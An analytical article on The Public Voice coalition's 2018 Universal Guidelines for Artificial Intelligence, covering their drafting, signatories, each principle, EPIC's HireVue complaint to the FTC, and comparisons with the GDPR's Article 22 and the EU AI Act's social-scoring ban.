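# The Public Voice coalition and the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence (2018)

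## The coalition, the Brussels launch and the signatories

The Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence (UGAI) are a one-page statement of twelve principles for the design and use of AI. The Public Voice, a coalition of civil society organisations, released them in Brussels on 23 October 2018. They set out two rights for individuals (to know the basis of an AI decision, and to have a person make the final determination), eight obligations for the institutions behind AI systems, and two prohibitions, on secret profiling and on general-purpose government scores for citizens. The last obligation is to shut down a system once humans can no longer control it. The guidelines have no legal force. The drafters hoped that governments would write them into national law and international agreements, and that engineers would build them into systems.

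The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, led the work on the text. EPIC dates from 1994. According to its *Online Guide to Privacy Resources*, its early concerns included medical records, the sale of consumer data and the Clipper Chip. The chip was a US government design for an encryption chip to which officials would hold a spare key. EPIC litigates, publishes reports and runs conferences. In 1996 it set up The Public Voice coalition to bring non-governmental organisations (NGOs) into meetings where governments decide internet policy, and sometimes to pay their travel. The Public Voice reports that the Ford Foundation and the Open Society Institute supplied the first money and that EPIC later took over the funding. The Public Voice was a coalition in the sense that many groups helped to organise its events, but EPIC's own staff handled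 the registrations and enquiries for the 2018 launch.

### From encryption policy to a seat at the OECD

The organisers of the first Public Voice event, in 1996, held a civil society conference beside an official meeting and presented the officials with a text. The coalition was still using this method 22 years later. The officials were government experts at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly developed countries whose recommendations are not binding but often shape national law. They were due to discuss cryptography on 26 and 27 September. EPIC and the French magazine *Planète Internet* held their conference in Paris on 25 September. Thorel's *Cryptologie* (1996), the announcement sent to journalists and others, advertised the cryptographers Phil Zimmermann, Whitfield Diffie, Ross Anderson and Matt Blaze, along with officials from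 Australia and Germany.

The issue was key escrow, a scheme in which a "trusted third party" would keep copies of people's encryption keys and hand them to the police on demand. Thirteen organisations signed a resolution, which EPIC circulated as *Int'l Crypto Resolution Released in Paris* (1996). The signatories called key escrow a direct threat to privacy and urged the OECD to start from the right of citizens to communicate in private.

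The OECD's experts had finished their guidelines by January 1997. EPIC's *OECD Cryptography Policy Guidelines* (1997) welcomed their emphasis on "voluntary, market-driven development" of cryptography and their strong privacy principle. Marc Rotenberg, EPIC's president, retold the story in *The Future of Innovation and Digital Transformation* (2018), his remarks to an OECD meeting, and acknowledged that the guidelines had also recognised the concerns of law enforcement. The order of events is clear, but neither account offers evidence that the conference changed any expert's mind.

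The coalition held further events alongside OECD meetings in Ottawa (1998), Dubai (2001) and Honolulu (2003), and in December 2004 it met in Cape Town alongside ICANN, the corporation that coordinates internet domain names. It made its largest gain in Seoul in June 2008, during an OECD ministerial meeting on the internet economy. By The Public Voice's count, more than 150 people from 15 countries attended the civil society and labour forum there. The coalition also produced a declaration, which 86 organisations had signed by January 2009, according to CSISAC's *OECD Ministerial* (2009).

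Business and trade unions had taken part in the OECD's work through advisory committees since 1962, and civil society groups had spent more than a decade asking for the same standing. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the OECD committee responsible for internet policy accepted a Public Voice proposal in December 2008 to create the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC). This gave civil society a permanent channel into OECD digital policy. CSISAC members must endorse the Seoul declaration and may not represent a business or a government.

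CSISAC kept close ties to its parent. It lists EPIC's Public Voice Project among its donors, and Rotenberg came first in the 2017 election for its steering committee, with 37 votes from 66 ballots (CSISAC, 2021). In October 2018 CSISAC invited its members to sign the UGAI and announced that it would make them the main reference for its own work on AI. This support was useful, but it should not count as an independent assessment of the text because Rotenberg helped to run CSISAC.

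### The Madrid declaration

The same invitation, CSISAC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), named the Madrid Privacy Declaration as the "main reference document" for the UGAI. The Public Voice had issued that declaration on 3 November 2009 alongside the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners, an annual meeting of the officials who enforce privacy law in their countries.

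The Public Voice's *The Madrid Privacy Declaration* has ten points. Three reaffirm support for fair information practices, independent data protection authorities, and technologies that minimise the collection of personal data. Four urge governments to ratify the Council of Europe's data protection treaty (Convention 108), pass privacy laws where they have none, enforce the laws they have, and make sure that people learn promptly when their data has been improperly disclosed or used. One calls for research into whether "de-identified" data really protects anonymity. The remaining two call for a moratorium on new systems of mass surveillance, including facial recognition, pending independent evaluation and democratic debate, and for a new international privacy framework with civil society taking full part.

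None of this concerns AI or automated decisions, and CSISAC did not explain why the declaration should be the main reference. The most likely reason is that the declaration and the UGAI have a similar structure. The first of the declaration's ten points describes fair information practices as placing obligations on those who collect personal information and giving rights to the people it concerns. The UGAI have the same two parties. In the accompanying explanatory memorandum, The Public Voice traces the pairing of "institutions" and "individuals" directly to fair information practices. The moratorium is also a forerunner of the UGAI's two prohibitions, but it is milder because it can end.

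The Madrid Declaration was also a political precedent. World Privacy Forum's *WPF is signatory to the Madrid Declaration* counted more than 100 signatories, and EDRi's *Declaration on Global Privacy Standards* reported that Canada's privacy commissioner and two European officials supported it from the platform. Still, "main reference" overstates how much the content of the guidelines owes to the declaration. The memorandum lists it as one of about twenty references, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the engineering body IEEE's work on ethical design, and the Future of Life Institute's 2017 Asilomar AI Principles.

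### Drafting and release

Rotenberg was the central figure in the drafting. He asked several groups, including EPIC's advisory board, to comment on a one-page text. Lorraine Kisselburgh, a social scientist from Purdue University who was then a scholar in residence at EPIC, helped develop it. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a partner organisation, treated the guidelines as his, writing in *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence of EPIC* (2018) that Rotenberg had "recently published" them and would soon open them for signature.

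The surviving October draft, which The Public Voice dated 9 October, includes an email address for comments and already gives the date and place of the launch. CSISAC was collecting signatures by 17 October, so outsiders who first saw the text in that draft had about a week to propose changes before others began to sign. Rotenberg told the OECD in November that the guidelines had followed "extensive consultation" with experts, human rights advocates and civil society leaders, but he didn't name any of them. Earlier rounds of consultation may well have taken place in private.

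EPIC's *Cynthia Dwork on AI Guidelines* (2018) is a public record of one consultation, a visit by Dwork, a Microsoft computer scientist and EPIC adviser known for her work on privacy and algorithmic fairness. She objected that a demand for fair algorithms is hard to interpret because "there is no source of ground truth." Rotenberg replied that this might be a reason to leave decisions to people. Dwork disagreed, saying that people do little better and that a tool can be useful without being perfect. She also doubted that transparency would solve the problem, and preferred testing systems and asking why two similar people get different results. The drafters adjusted the fairness principle and several others before release. Dwork is not listed among the signatories.

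The Public Voice launched the guidelines on the afternoon of 23 October, at its symposium during the 40th commissioners' conference. The commissioners had finished their closed session at the Palais d'Egmont that morning, leaving the afternoon free for side events. The symposium programme, *AI, Ethics, and Fundamental Rights* (The Public Voice, 2018), lists the event in the same building from 14:30 to 17:30, with the philosopher and lawyer Anita Allen as keynote speaker and Rotenberg as moderator of the second panel. Only people registered for the main conference could attend.

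EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018) says the UGAI was announced "at the data protection commissioners conference", so a reader could easily think it was on the official agenda. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy regulator and that year's host, accepted side events from third parties but, according to the conference website (ICDPPC, 2018), "does not in any way endorse" them or their content. The commissioners adopted their own declaration on ethics and data protection in AI, which the EDPS had co-written, and did not adopt the UGAI.

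Giovanni Buttarelli, the European Data Protection Supervisor, endorsed the UGAI at the symposium in a personal capacity. His name and title are on the list of individual signatories, but his institution is not on the list of organisations. Other regulators did not follow him. The programme listed the heads of the Argentine, Austrian, British, French and Irish data protection authorities as speakers, but none of them is on the list of signatories.

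### Who signed

At launch EPIC reported more than 150 expert signatories and 40 NGOs from 30 countries, the same figures it had given in its notice before the event. Within days, in a post inviting more people to sign, it reported over 200 individuals and 50 organisations. By 28 February 2019 there were more than 250 experts and 60 organisations from 40 countries, according to EPIC's *Representatives Lawrence and Khana Introduce Resolution on AI Policy* (2019). Kisselburgh and Rotenberg, writing in November 2021, counted more than 300 experts.

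The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which now promotes the guidelines, gives the fullest list of signatories in *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023). The list contains 76 organisations and about 330 individuals under the heading "2018". The heading is not quite right, because one of the 76, the Spanish company Kanteron Systems, announced its endorsement only in January 2020, in *Kanteron endorses the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

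Consumer and privacy groups form the core of the list of organisations. They include BEUC (the umbrella body for European consumer organisations), the Consumer Federation of America, Public Citizen, the Norwegian Consumer Council, Privacy International, the World Privacy Forum, Poland's Panoptykon Foundation and several digital rights groups from Latin America. The most prominent scientific signatory is the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which EPIC mentioned in nearly every statement. The Federation of American Scientists also signed. Earlier that year, EPIC and AAAS had joined two engineering and computing societies, the IEEE and the ACM, in petitioning the White House to take public comments on AI policy, but neither the IEEE nor the ACM is on the UGAI list. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg's later reference to "leading scientific and computing societies" among the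 endorsers is therefore generous, since the only computing body on the list is a professional college of IT engineers in Andalusia. Few companies signed, and apart from the staffing firm Adecco, they are mostly small.

The strongest group among the individual signatories is the legal scholars, who include Danielle Citron, Julie Cohen, Mireille Hildebrandt, Frank Pasquale, Tim Wu and Jonathan Zittrain. The computer scientists include Harold Abelson, James Hendler, Ben Shneiderman and Terry Winograd. Joy Buolamwini, Safiya Noble and Cathy O'Neil, three of the best-known critics of biased algorithms, also signed, as did the security expert Bruce Schneier and the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov.

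Google, DeepMind, OpenAI, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM, the companies building the most advanced AI, did not sign, though one individual signatory gave Google as an affiliation. The list also lacks the researchers who study how advanced AI might escape human control, such as Stuart Russell, Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute did not sign either, even though the memorandum cites the latter's Asilomar principles. The signatories closest to that field are the machine ethicist Wendell Wallach and the roboticist Noel Sharkey. This is a real gap for a text whose final principle is about loss of control, but it may only reflect whom EPIC knew and asked, since the list does not show who declined and who was never invited.

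Anyone could sign through a web page, and some entries in the list of signatories are unreliable. The organisations include "Nn3rBi4GwJMRk", supposedly of Fiji, and "tsokebwank", of Nepal. John Podesta, the former White House chief of staff, and at least two other people appear twice. One signatory gave "friend" as an affiliation. Mexico's education ministry is listed as an organisation, but it is unclear from the entry whether the ministry decided to sign or an employee filled in the form.

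EPIC also overstated who the signatories were. In October it counted 200 "individuals" and 50 "organizations", but in a speech to the OECD in November, Rotenberg called them "experts" and "NGOs". The full list includes commercial firms, an undergraduate, a retired philosopher and dozens of people with no stated affiliation. The totals are decent evidence that the text spread quickly through a transatlantic network of privacy advocates and academics, but poor evidence of agreement among AI experts in general. The recognisable names are more informative than the totals. Signing did not oblige an organisation to change anything it did.

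### The claim to be first

EPIC called the UGAI "the first human rights framework for AI" at the launch, and Rotenberg repeated the phrase to the OECD a month later. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg used it again in *Next Steps on the U.S. AI Bill of Rights* (2021). It also appears in Blinken Open Society Archives' *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, alongside EPIC's endorsement totals, so the archive probably took the phrase from EPIC rather than making a separate judgement.

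The Toronto Declaration is a counterexample. Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now launched it on 16 May 2018, five months before Brussels, and Access Now (2018) described it as "a declaration on human rights and artificial intelligence". EPIC's circle knew of it, since the memorandum lists it as a reference. Fanny Hidvégi and Estelle Massé of Access Now are listed in the declaration's credits and among the organisers of the Brussels symposium. Two members of the Toronto steering committee, Solon Barocas and Malavika Jayaram, signed the UGAI, but Access Now did not.

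On the ordinary meaning of the words, EPIC's claim that the UGAI were the first such framework is wrong, because the Toronto text is earlier. It also rests more squarely on human rights than the UGAI, which the memorandum describes as a mixture of human rights doctrine, data protection law and ethical guidelines. The claim could be defended if "framework" means a general list of rights and duties covering AI as a whole, though EPIC never added that qualification. The Toronto text, whose full title is *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, deals mainly with the subjects in its title, while the UGAI cover transparency, human decisions, data quality, physical safety, cybersecurity and shutdown.

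## The rights of individuals and the duties of institutions

The first nine principles follow the data protection model of rights for individuals and duties for institutions. In the explanatory memorandum, The Public Voice describes institutions as the public and private bodies that develop and deploy AI systems. It chose "institution" over "organization" to stress that the obligations are permanent. Unlike the October draft, the final text also holds those who fund the systems responsible. The drafters never divided the duties among funders, developers and deployers, so when one company builds a system and another uses it, each can claim that a duty belongs to the other.

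The Public Voice meant the guidelines to cover only systems that affect people's rights, but it stated this limit in the memorandum, not in the one-page text. It didn't define AI beyond assuming "some degree of automated decision-making". An advantage of this open definition is that a simple formula for ranking benefit claims falls under the same duties as a large neural network. But it also lets an institution argue that its product isn't AI or doesn't affect anyone's rights, and the guidelines don't assign anyone to settle the dispute.

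### Transparency and human determination

Principle 1 gives individuals the right to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them, including the factors, logic and techniques behind it. The institution that made the decision presumably owes the explanation, though the principle doesn't specify who does. In the memorandum, The Public Voice mainly emphasizes adverse decisions, such as a refused loan. It concedes that the person affected may not be able to interpret the basis of a particular decision, but insists that an explanation must be possible. Neither the guidelines nor the memorandum specifies whether an institution may refuse to explain a decision to protect a trade secret, or whether it must provide an explanation without being asked.

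Principle 2 reads in full: "All individuals have the right to a final determination made by a person." The wording is the same in the draft and the final text and includes no exceptions. Taken literally, it would require a person to approve each turn of a self-driving car.

In its memorandum, The Public Voice greatly narrows the right to a human determination. It accepts that in many cases, such as an autonomous vehicle, it is impractical to insert a human decision before the automated one. It says the principle should mean that a person assesses the outcome when an automated system fails. The person would therefore review a decision only after a failure, rather than make it.

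The passage could be an exception for cases where prior review is impractical, which would leave the full right in place for loans, jobs and benefits, or it could explain how to read the whole principle. The first reading fits the one-page text better, but a lender with a million applications a year can plead impracticality as easily as a carmaker can. And if a credit model rejects a creditworthy applicant while working as its owner intended, the owner will not think that anything has failed.

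The EU had already written a narrower right into law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to avoid fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

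The UGAI right to a human decision is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, since it isn't limited to solely automated decisions or to those with significant effects, and it has no list of exceptions. Article 22 is more useful to someone with a grievance because it lets them contest the decision, whereas the UGAI provide for a human decision-maker but no right to be heard by one. Regulators and courts can also enforce Article 22.

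Neither text specifies how carefully the human has to look. An employee who approves every recommendation on a screen has arguably made a "final determination". The Global Privacy Assembly, as the commissioners' conference is now called, addressed this problem in its *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025). The assembly noted that some privacy laws treat a decision as fully automated if the human oversight is not meaningful. It wanted overseers to have relevant expertise, enough time, a reasonable workload and the authority to overrule the system without fear of reprisal. It suggested that organisations test overseers by inserting deliberately wrong decisions into their work, to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

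The resolution also distinguishes oversight, which runs through the whole process, from review, which comes after a decision. The regulators thought oversight was unlikely to be meaningful if people could seek recourse only after they had felt the effects. The memorandum's fallback is too weak by that standard. The regulators accepted that some systems make decisions too fast and too often for anyone to check each case, and suggested examining samples instead. Sampling can catch errors that nobody has complained about, but it does little for a person whose case falls outside the sample. The resolution is not binding and does not cite the UGAI, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) abstained.

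The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of revisions to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi reported that a compromise text the member states were discussing appeared to drop the change. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, as White explained in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the proposal is not yet law.

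### Identification, fairness and assessment

Principle 3 requires that the public know which institution is responsible for an AI system. The draft had referred to the "true operator", apparently to cover companies that hide behind a contractor or a brand. The Public Voice justifies the duty on the grounds that a system typically holds a great deal of information about a person who may not even know who runs it. But the principle does not require anyone to tell people that an AI system has made a decision about them, and without knowing that, they can hardly ask for an explanation or a human determination.

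Principle 4 forbids "unfair bias" and "impermissible discriminatory decisions", whereas the draft forbade "bias" outright. The Public Voice says in the memorandum that all automated systems reflect bias and discrimination, so no institution could have complied with the earlier wording. Institutions can comply with the new wording, but each must judge whether the bias in its own product is unfair. The Public Voice admits that it has no simple test for this and that the answer often depends on context. It adds that measuring outcomes is not enough, and that institutions must also consider injustices that existed before the system and that the system may amplify.

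Principle 5 changed the most. The draft said only that institutions must be responsible for decisions made by an AI system. The final text keeps that sentence and adds that they may deploy a system only after an "adequate evaluation" of its aims, benefits and risks. The memorandum extends this duty to assessment during deployment and states that a central purpose of the assessment is to decide whether the system should exist. If the assessment reveals substantial risks, for example to public safety or cybersecurity, "the project should not move forward".

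This makes assessment potentially the most demanding of the nine principles. Many impact assessments assume that a project will go ahead and look for ways to reduce its effects, whereas this one can end in a refusal to build. The rule is also cruder than the principle it explains, which calls for evaluating benefits as well as risks. Under the memorandum, a substantial risk seems to be enough to stop a project, whatever the benefits. A strict reading would rule out most medical robots and every self-driving car. The rule more likely refers to risks that remain after safety measures, since principle 8 requires such measures, but the memorandum does not say so. It also does not specify who carries out the assessment, whether anyone outside sees it, or what makes it "adequate", so a company that has already spent heavily on a system can assess and approve that system itself.

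### Accuracy, data, safety and security

Principle 6 requires institutions to ensure the accuracy, reliability and validity of decisions. The Public Voice wants the three terms to apply both separately and together, but does not define them. In ordinary usage, accuracy is how often a system is right, reliability is how consistent it is, and validity is whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. A hiring test could give the same candidate the same score every time and still not predict how well that person would do the job. As written, the duty to "ensure" all three allows no exceptions. No real system is free of error, so the principle needs a tolerable error rate, which the drafters did not supply.

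The draft had also required replicability, meaning that someone could repeat the process and get the same result. The drafters removed this requirement without giving a reason in the memorandum. It would have let outside investigators check a disputed decision by running the process again.

The other deletion was in principle 7, on data quality. The principle requires institutions to establish where their data comes from and ensure that it is good enough and relevant. The draft had also barred them from reusing data collected for AI beyond its original purpose. The removal is surprising in a text rooted in data protection law, where purpose limitation is a basic rule. The loss is smaller than it looks, because the deleted sentence did not clearly cover data that a company gathers for some other reason and later feeds to an AI system. The memorandum's only comment on principle 7 is that it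 follows from principle 6.

Principle 8 applies to AI systems that direct or control physical devices. Institutions must assess the risks to public safety and implement safety controls. The draft did not include the requirement for controls. The principle does not cover systems that cause harm only through software or advice. Principle 9 requires institutions to secure their AI systems against cybersecurity threats. The Public Voice points out that hostile actors may attack even a well-designed system, but it sets no security standard. The principle also does not address attackers who use AI.

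### The HireVue complaint

EPIC applied the principles to a company a year after the launch. On 6 November 2019 it asked the FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to investigate HireVue, a Utah firm that sells video job interviews. Candidates answered questions on webcam, and HireVue's software assessed their suitability. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, more than 700 employers used the service, and facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score.

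EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) accused HireVue of deception for denying that it used facial recognition, although the FTC's definition includes technology that merely detects the geometry of a face. It also argued that HireVue's secret scoring was unfair because it caused candidates substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid. To support the unfairness charge, EPIC cited first the OECD AI Principles and then the UGAI.

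EPIC gave the OECD principles more weight than the UGAI. It called the OECD principles "minimal standards", noted that the United States had endorsed them, and argued that they were "established public policies", which the FTC can consider when deciding whether a practice is unfair. EPIC called the UGAI only "recommended standards" and alleged violations of four of its twelve principles.

| UGAI principle | EPIC's allegation | Comparison with the principle |
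|---|---|---|
| Transparency | HireVue does not give candidates the training data, factors, logic or techniques behind an assessment | The principle does not mention training data |
| Fairness | HireVue has not established that its assessments are free of unfair bias and impermissible discrimination | EPIC alleged a lack of proof here, not bias itself |
| Assessment and accountability | HireVue has not adequately evaluated whether purpose, objectives and benefits outweigh the risks | The principle requires an evaluation but does not say that benefits must outweigh risks |
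| Accuracy, reliability and validity | HireVue has not ensured any of the three | EPIC alleged each failure separately, as the memorandum allows |

EPIC left the right to human determination off the list, even though it complained that candidates could not meaningfully challenge their assessments. This is probably because employers made the hiring decisions, so HireVue could have answered that a person made the final decision. EPIC also left out the ban on secret profiling, although it called the algorithms secret throughout. It still wanted replicability, and its complaint described HireVue's results as "biased, unprovable, and not replicable", a phrase the National Law Review quoted.

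EPIC's case page records no response from the FTC. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had given up facial analysis, and EPIC (2021) presented the news as a step by a company facing its complaint. But according to *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, from SHRM, the US association for human resources managers, the company said it had dropped the feature in March 2020, four months after the complaint, because internal research showed that visual analysis no longer added much to the analysis of language. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, acknowledged in WIRED's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) that public outcry had played a part and that the feature "wasn't worth the concern". The complaint probably added to that outcry, but nothing in either report suggests that the UGAI did.

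HireVue's change also left most of EPIC's allegations under the UGAI unresolved. The company continued to analyse speech, intonation and behaviour. Parker told SHRM that HireVue could publish its algorithms but that this would not help anyone, because employers used thousands of customised models. The closest the company came to compliance was an audit by the firm of Cathy O'Neil, who had signed the UGAI. The audit concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but it examined only one representative use, the hiring of early-career candidates.

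### Principles without sanctions

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared AI development with medicine, which also works from a few broad principles. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and they have long-standing professional norms, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and licensing boards and courts that can punish them. He argued that AI developers have no comparable versions of these. He cited a meta-analysis which found that a code of ethics does not measurably reduce misconduct unless the organisation builds it into its culture and actively enforces it. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 guidelines, not including the UGAI, and asked whether such texts affect decisions in AI development. His short answer was "No, most often not."

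The HireVue case shows that the UGAI lacked a means of enforcement. Nobody had the power to make HireVue follow the guidelines, so EPIC had to rely on the FTC's powers, and the FTC took no public action. The guidelines were also vague enough that HireVue could have replied that its own evaluation was "adequate".

Other parts of the criticism apply less well to the UGAI. Hagendorff especially worried about companies that write their own guidelines to persuade legislators that laws are unnecessary, but EPIC is an outside critic of those companies and wanted the principles in law. Mittelstadt objected that many initiatives focus on the conduct of individual professionals and rarely question whether a particular application is legitimate. The UGAI place their duties on institutions, and the assessment principle, as the memorandum explains it, can stop a project. Mittelstadt also wanted binding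 accountability structures, which is close to what the drafters asked governments for.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in 2023. The best company scored 83.3% and the worst 13.3%. Companies can therefore behave well under voluntary commitments, though a high score does not prove that the commitments caused the behavior. The study recommends that future commitments have clear definitions, fit each company's role and allow public verification, and the UGAI do poorly on all three criteria.

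People with complaints about HireVue's interviews have since relied on statutes. The plaintiffs in *Deyerler v. HireVue Inc* used Illinois's biometric privacy act. In July 2024 the pharmacy chain CVS privately settled a proposed class action by an applicant who argued that its HireVue interviews amounted to a lie detector test under Massachusetts law (*AI Job Screening, Interview & Hiring Lawsuits*). In March 2025 the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, filed a complaint under Colorado's anti-discrimination law for a Deaf Pawnee woman whom the software company Intuit had denied a promotion. She alleged that the interview tool lacked subtitles for some questions and instructions and could not accurately transcribe her speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025). Her allegations would fit the UGAI's accuracy and fairness principles,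 but the basis for her legal claim was the Colorado law.

The FTC has acted on inaccurate AI where a company lied about how accurate it was. In 2025 it proposed a consent agreement with Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate when the real figure was 53%. EPIC (2025) supported the agreement and urged the FTC to treat such practices as unfair as well as deceptive, much as it had in its HireVue complaint.

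## The bans on secret profiling and unitary scoring, and the duty to terminate

The first nine principles set conditions that an institution must meet when it uses AI. The last three limit what it may do with AI, and cover secret profiling, government scoring and loss of control.

In the memorandum, The Public Voice says that the UGAI include "new principles not previously found in similar policy frameworks", but it doesn't say which ones. The last three are the most likely candidates, since many of the others adapt familiar rules from data protection law.

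The ban on secret profiling is the least new, since it applies a rule from 1973 to AI. That year, an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare proposed five rules for computerised records. The first, as quoted in EPIC's *The Code of Fair Information Practices*, was that there must be no personal data systems "whose very existence is secret". According to *History of the Privacy Act of 1974*, the US Privacy Act reflects this rule. The memorandum lists that act among its references.

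The guidelines had a better claim to be new on scoring and termination, at least compared with the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which the memorandum also cites. None of the 23 Asilomar principles mentions scoring. The closest one bars applying AI to personal data in ways that unreasonably curtail people's liberty. One principle has humans choose "how and whether to delegate decisions", and another calls for strict control measures on systems that improve or copy themselves, but neither covers what should happen if control fails.

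### Secret profiling

The Public Voice derives principle 10 from the duty to identify the institution behind an AI system. The public can't find out who runs a system if it doesn't know that the system exists. The coalition says the principle aims to avoid a growing imbalance of information between institutions and individuals, and to make independent accountability possible.

The October draft banned a "secret profile on an individual", and the final text bans a "secret profiling system". The drafters gave no reason for the change. The earlier wording would have covered any confidential file on one person, including a detective's notes on a suspect. The final wording does not cover a single file, but it applies to a system even before it has profiled anyone.

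The change also removed some protection for individuals. Suppose a data broker announces on its website that it profiles every adult in the country, but refuses to show anyone their own profile. The broker would have breached the draft, but it can argue that it complies with the final text because its system is public knowledge. The second rule of the 1973 code addressed this by requiring a way for people to find out what a record contains about them and how it is used. The UGAI give people access only to the basis of an AI decision, which does not help them until there is a decision.

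The drafters did not define "secret" either. If it refers only to the existence of the system, as in 1973, few commercial products would break the rule, but most would if it also refers to the method. The narrower reading would explain why EPIC left this principle out of its complaint against HireVue, which sold its assessments openly and kept only the algorithms secret. The ban has no exception for police or intelligence agencies. A government that adopted it would almost certainly add one, and the guidelines give no indication of how narrow it should be.

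### The Tirana declaration

In October 2019, a year after the Brussels launch, Rotenberg presented the coalition's call for a moratorium on facial recognition for mass surveillance at the commissioners' conference in Tirana, Albania. People often can't detect this form of identification. The Public Voice's *Declaration* (2019) warned that the technology can amplify "identification asymmetry", the term the memorandum had used in 2018 to justify the identification duty. The declaration also recalled the moratorium that civil society had demanded in Madrid in 2009.

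The declaration urged countries to do four things:

- suspend further deployment of facial recognition for mass surveillance
- review all existing facial recognition systems and destroy any personal data that operators had obtained unlawfully
- research the technology's bias, its risks to privacy and security, and its social effects
- establish legal rules, technical standards and ethical guidelines before any further deployment

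Like the Madrid moratorium, this was milder than an outright ban, and The Public Voice accepted that some facial recognition benefits users by confirming who they are. But the declaration also opposed surveillance that principle 10 misses because it is not secret, such as a city's use of face-scanning cameras with signs announcing them.

More than 60 organisations had signed the call for a moratorium on facial recognition by 23 October 2019, according to EPIC's *Civil Society Urges Global Moratorium on Facial Recognition* (2019), and more than 110 by March 2023, according to EPIC's *Reason Magazine* (2023). They included the EFF and Fight for the Future in the United States and the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis, which listed Privacy International, the Algorithmic Justice League and Access Now among the other signatories. Access Now had not signed the UGAI, so the narrower demand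 attracted at least one important group that the broader text had not.

Schneier (2019), in *Public Voice Launches Petition for an International Moratorium on Using Facial Recognition*, urged his readers to sign the petition. He did not expect countries to "magically adopt" the moratorium, but he thought it was important to register dissent. The EU has since banned some of the practices at issue. The prohibitions listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases and the use of real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in public places.

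### Unitary scoring

Principle 11 is the only one addressed to national governments alone. The October draft forbade a national government to keep any "score on its citizens or residents". Read literally, this would have outlawed national exam marks and the risk ratings that tax offices use to choose whom to audit. The final text forbids only a "general-purpose score". The Public Voice did not explain the revision, but the draft was unworkable, and the memorandum describes a narrower danger than the draft did.

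The ban on unitary scoring addresses the danger of a single number that a government assigns to a person and uses for many purposes. The Public Voice compares this score with universal identifiers, such as one ID number for every public service, which data protection law often restricts because they make it easy to link records. It considers a universal score worse because the score also predetermines how a person will fare in many areas of life. Someone who pays a bill late might then have trouble renting a flat or getting a job, although a late payment is weak evidence of how they would behave as a tenant or employee.

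In the memorandum, The Public Voice gives one argument for binding only governments. It concedes that general-purpose scores may also emerge in the private sector, but thinks competition and regulation could conceivably restrain them. If a government assigns the score, the coalition sees "not even the possibility of counterbalance".

Competition is the weaker half of this argument. Credit agencies sell to lenders, who can drop an agency whose scores are bad, but the people being scored usually have no such choice. Agencies therefore compete to predict defaults, which may make scores more accurate but gives them no reason to limit the data they collect or to hear complaints.

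Regulation has done better. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, describes two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party, such as a bank, relies heavily on it. In a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that people are entitled to meaningful information about the procedures and principles behind a score. Both rulings support the drafters' view that the law can restrain private scores.

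But the law can restrain governments too. The same analysis reports that SyRI, a Dutch government system for flagging possible fraud, was found unlawful, and that the Dutch data protection authority ruled against the tax administration's blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Neither was a general-purpose score, but both cases show that a counterbalance is possible in countries with independent courts and regulators. The Public Voice's claim holds best for countries without such institutions, whose governments are also the least likely to adopt the UGAI. A better argument for treating governments more strictly is that people can't opt out of the state and depend on it for services they can't get elsewhere.

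The wording leaves other ways around the ban. A city or province could run a general-purpose score, because the clause applies only to national governments. A national government could also buy a score from a company and argue that it had neither established nor maintained the score.

### The EU's ban on social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU AI Act covers much of the same ground in binding law. It took effect on 2 February 2025.

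| | UGAI principle 11 | Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | National governments | Public bodies and private companies, whether they supply the system or use it |
| Conduct | Establishing or maintaining a general-purpose score | Supplying or using an AI system that evaluates or classifies people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics |
| Harm | None required | Worse treatment in an unrelated social context, or treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour |
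| Scores bought from others | Not clearly covered | Covered |

The EU ban covers far more actors than the UGAI ban but a narrower range of harm. A government that gave every citizen a general score and never used it would breach the UGAI. Under the AI Act, someone would have to show that the score leads to bad treatment, or that the system could lead to it or was intended to. That last condition narrows the difference, since it is hard to imagine a government building such a score with no use in mind.

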